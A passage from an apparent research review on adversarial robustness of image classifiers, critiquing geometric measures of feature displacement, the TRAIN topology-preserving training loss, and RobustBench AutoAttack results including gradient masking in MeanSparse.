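The accuracy ranking uses each network's own training attack, while the displacement ranking averages over all three attacks. To remove this difference, the next table shows every network's accuracy, in per cent, under every attack at the highest budget. The last column gives the displacement under FGSM.

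| Training | Clean | FGSM | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 89.3 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 85.9 | 53.3 | 38.9 | 75.6 | 0.206 |
| $\ell_2$ | 89.7 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 75.8 | About 0.25 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 91.4 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 74.1 | 0.300 |

Under FGSM, accuracy and displacement rank the four kinds of network in the same order. The conflict also weakens if both measures use each network's own attack, because the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks then have a displacement of 0.133, compared with 0.206 for the FGSM-trained networks. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the choice of attack explains the disagreement, and present geometry as a way to compare networks across attacks. But testing every network against the same strong attack would also make them comparable.

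At the highest budget, the average perturbation had an $\ell_2$ length of 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.64 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were therefore trained against the weakest attack, and their accuracy of 74.1% was measured against the same attack. FGSM stays within the same $\ell_\infty$ radius and lowers their accuracy to 19.2%, so their robust accuracy at that radius is at most 19.2%.

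Even the FGSM results may be too optimistic. The FGSM-trained networks scored 53.3% under FGSM but only 38.9% under the $\ell_2$ attack, whose perturbations were little more than half as long. This comparison is not conclusive, because the $\ell_2$ attack can change individual pixels by more than FGSM can. But Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had a similar weakness. A many-step attack such as PGD would be a better test, but none of the experiments used one.

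Another problem is that the main measurements use a three-dimensional map of the 64 features instead of the features themselves. M-PHATE makes this map by linking nearby points in a graph and placing them according to how easily a random walk travels between them. The graph also links each attacked picture to its clean version, with a strength that depends on how far the picture's features moved relative to the average movement in that network. If every picture's features moved twice as far, these links would be just as strong, so the map may hide part of the difference between networks.

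Compressing 64 dimensions to three also disturbs the neighbourhoods. When Ismalej and colleagues attacked the undefended networks with FGSM at the second-highest budget, neighbour recovery was 25% in the three-dimensional map but 87% in the original features. The networks classified only 29.6% of these attacked pictures correctly, so many pictures received a wrong label while remaining close to their own clean version in those features. Neighbour recovery can therefore be high in a network that is easy to fool.

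Normalised displacement has a similar limitation, because it compares how far the features move with the typical distance between two clean pictures, whereas the earlier bound uses the features' distance to the decision boundary. Under FGSM at the highest budget, $\ell_\infty$ training reduced displacement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. This is not surprising, since a smaller displacement does not help a picture whose features still cross the boundary.

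Ismalej and colleagues also used a permutation test to check whether the overall clouds of clean and attacked features differ more than random divisions of the same points would. For the smallest perturbations, the p-value in the original features was 1.000. Each attacked point is a slightly shifted copy of a clean one, so the two clouds are more alike than random divisions usually are. The test doesn't account for this pairing, so it can miss small but consistent movements.

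*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) concerns natural changes in the data, such as blur or a newly collected test set, rather than attacks. Across saved versions of a network, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, had a rank correlation of −0.88 with a measure of how complicated the links between neighbouring features are. The correlation with the average length of the features was slightly stronger, at −0.91. Hazratian and Zia describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. They ran no adversarial attacks, so their results do not show that this geometry protects a network from an attacker.

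### Preserving relations between pictures

Adversarial training also changes how clean images relate to each other in feature space. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, suggest that this change is why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. They use "topology" to mean which images are neighbours, and they do not use persistent homology.

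Their topology score is the accuracy of a classifier that labels each test picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours in feature space. On CIFAR-100, the score for clean pictures was 77.1% with ordinary training and 52.6% with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier. It also fell as they gave more weight to the adversarial part of the TRADES loss. But the networks' own accuracies on clean pictures were similar to these scores, at 77.4% and 56.5%. The score measures how well the same features separate the same classes, so it would fall with clean accuracy whatever the cause. The experiment with their training method, TRAIN, is better evidence.

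TRAIN trains two networks at once. A standard network learns from clean pictures, while a second network undergoes adversarial training and also learns to imitate the relations between pictures in the first. Let $d_{ij}$ be one minus the cosine of the angle between the features of pictures $i$ and $j$ in the standard network, and let $\rho_j$ be the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. With the indices in the denominator made consistent, the probability that $i$ is a neighbour of $j$ is

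$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{kj}-\rho_j)\big)}.$$

The same formula gives $q_{i|j}$ for the second network, and the extra loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TP}}=\sum_{i\ne j}\left[p_{i|j}\log\frac{p_{i|j}}{q_{i|j}}+(1-p_{i|j})\log\frac{1-p_{i|j}}{1-q_{i|j}}\right].$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The second network minimises $L_{\mathrm{robust}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{TP}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{robust}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term.

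Suppose picture $j$ has two possible neighbours, at distances 0.2 and 1.0 in the standard network. Subtracting the smaller distance from both gives 0 and 0.8, so the weights are 2 and 1.2 and the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. If the distances in the second network are 0.5 and 0.7, its probabilities are about 0.526 and 0.474, and $j$ contributes about 0.04 to the loss. Training then tends to bring the closer neighbour closer relative to the other. Adding 0.3 to both distances in the second network would not change the loss. Mi and colleagues chose relative distances because the two feature spaces differ too much for the second network to match the absolute ones easily.

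In the published algorithm, $p$ comes from clean images and $q$ from attacked ones. The loss therefore constrains where the second network puts attacked features, which the earlier losses on clean features did not do. The target comes from a standard network whose own accuracy under PGD is zero.

### What the added term achieved

The table shows accuracies in per cent before and after Mi and colleagues added their loss to three kinds of adversarial training. ECAS is another variant of adversarial training. The attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and PGD took 20 steps.

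| Dataset | Base method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 86.69 → 88.85 | 53.45 → 55.64 | 48.95 → 50.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.72 → 87.07 | 56.10 → 58.51 | 53.40 → 54.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECAS | 84.57 → 85.26 | 55.86 → 56.23 | 52.10 → 52.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial training | 60.44 → 66.39 | 28.06 → 29.88 | 24.81 → 25.81 |
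| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.61 → 67.47 | 28.66 → 34.99 | 25.94 → 28.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECAS | 64.60 → 65.24 | 35.41 → 35.83 | 29.55 → 30.69 |

The paper's headline gain in robust accuracy, 6.33 percentage points, is for TRADES on CIFAR-100 under the PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 3.01 points. Mi and colleagues took the baseline scores, for TRADES without their loss, from an earlier paper, so small differences in training may account for part of the gain. With other training settings, the AutoAttack gain was only 1.38 points.

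They ran ordinary adversarial training themselves, which makes the comparison fairer. The added loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 point on CIFAR-100, and it raised clean accuracy by 2.16 and 5.95 points. Training time increased by about 3%. They used one random seed, so the smallest gains in the table could be due to chance.

Part of the benefit might come from having a standard network as a teacher rather than from preserving neighbours. LBGAT, an earlier method, also trains a standard network alongside the robust one, but it matches their scores instead of the relations between pictures. On CIFAR-100, adding LBGAT to ordinary adversarial training gave 25.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to TRAIN's 25.81%, but its clean accuracy was much lower, at 61.0% compared with 66.4%. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.27%, while TRAIN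 raised it to 50.89%.

The details of the geometric loss also matter. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, copying absolute distances raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points. Preserving relations during adversarial training can therefore improve robustness slightly, but it more clearly helps restore clean accuracy.

### Current AutoAttack scores

A gain of one to three points is small compared with what adversarial training has gained from more data and larger networks. The next table gives high scores against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, in per cent. The CIFAR results come from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and MeanSparse is a feature-space method described below.

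| Dataset and radius | Network | Additional training pictures | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | Not stated | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | About 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9 | 71.0 |

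The leaderboard changes slowly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the leaderboard's newest network dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same WideResNet-94-16 in first place on CIFAR-10. Networks not on the leaderboard may have higher scores, as some do for ImageNet.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) present AdvXL, a vision transformer with a billion weights. To save computation, they trained it first on small images with a two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Training still took about $6\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, 12 times as many as the best earlier network in their comparison. RobustBench does not report the computation used to achieve the CIFAR scores it lists.

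Additional data has also had a large effect on CIFAR-10 robustness. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 trained without additional images at 57.1% robust accuracy, and another trained with 50 million generated images at 70.7%. The training methods also differ, but the 13.6-point gap is several times the largest gain from TRAIN.

Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared 184 of the leaderboard's networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For networks robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The difference on CIFAR-100 was 17.5 points, so a geometric term that restores clean accuracy could be useful there even if it adds little robustness.

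### Geometric methods under the same attack

The next table lists CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for geometric methods under AutoAttack or a stronger attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design without the geometric method. The TRAIN results come from Mi and colleagues, and the rest come from RobustBench.

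| Geometric method | Adversarial training | Network | Clean | Robust | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian trained to resemble pictures | No | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 0.26 | 44.04 |
| Penalty on the curvature of the loss | No | ResNet-18 | 83.11 | 38.50 | 52.48 |
| Features and class vectors on a sphere | Yes | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.14 | 53.74 | 53.42 |
| TRAIN, added to TRADES | Yes | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.07 | 54.70 | 53.40 |
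| MeanSparse | Yes | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 73.10 | 73.71 |

The Jacobian method controls the form of the network's derivatives rather than their size, which may explain why it gives almost no protection. Defences that only separate the classes do no better against AutoAttack. Among the methods without adversarial training, only the curvature penalty does better, though it still falls well short of adversarial training. It compares the loss gradient at each picture with the gradient a short step away, in a direction that an attacker would choose, so, like adversarial training, it trains on more than the clean pictures.

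Adversarial training with the features and class vectors placed on a sphere scores 0.3 points higher than the comparison network. This small gain is not clearly due to geometry, because another WideResNet-34-20 on the leaderboard reached 54.39% through careful choices of ordinary training settings.

Standard attacks can overestimate robustness, as they did with MeanSparse. This method modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing feature values close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to block small movements that an attacker could exploit. Under standard AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the replacement also removes the gradient for small movements. When evaluators used a smooth approximation of this step to compute gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified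 network.

The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network, whose score went from 71.07% to an apparent 72.08% and then to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the leading network went from 42.67% to 44.78% and then to 42.25%. The apparent gains therefore probably came from gradient masking. Bunzel gives only the standard AutoAttack score for MeanSparse on ImageNet, so that figure may also be too high.

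Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound are usually tested at settings that RobustBench does not rank. *LipShiFT* (2025), for example, reports 71.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% under AutoAttack at a radius of 36/255. Two of the earlier results do match RobustBench's settings. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, BRONet's robust accuracy is 21.0%, far below the leading 73.71%. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, Chiron and colleagues' best constrained network had 51.8% robust accuracy, while the 20 networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 76.4%.

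No matched comparison seems to exist for barcode losses on hidden features, for Yang and colleagues' penalty on singular values up to the feature space, or for methods that directly reduce superposition.
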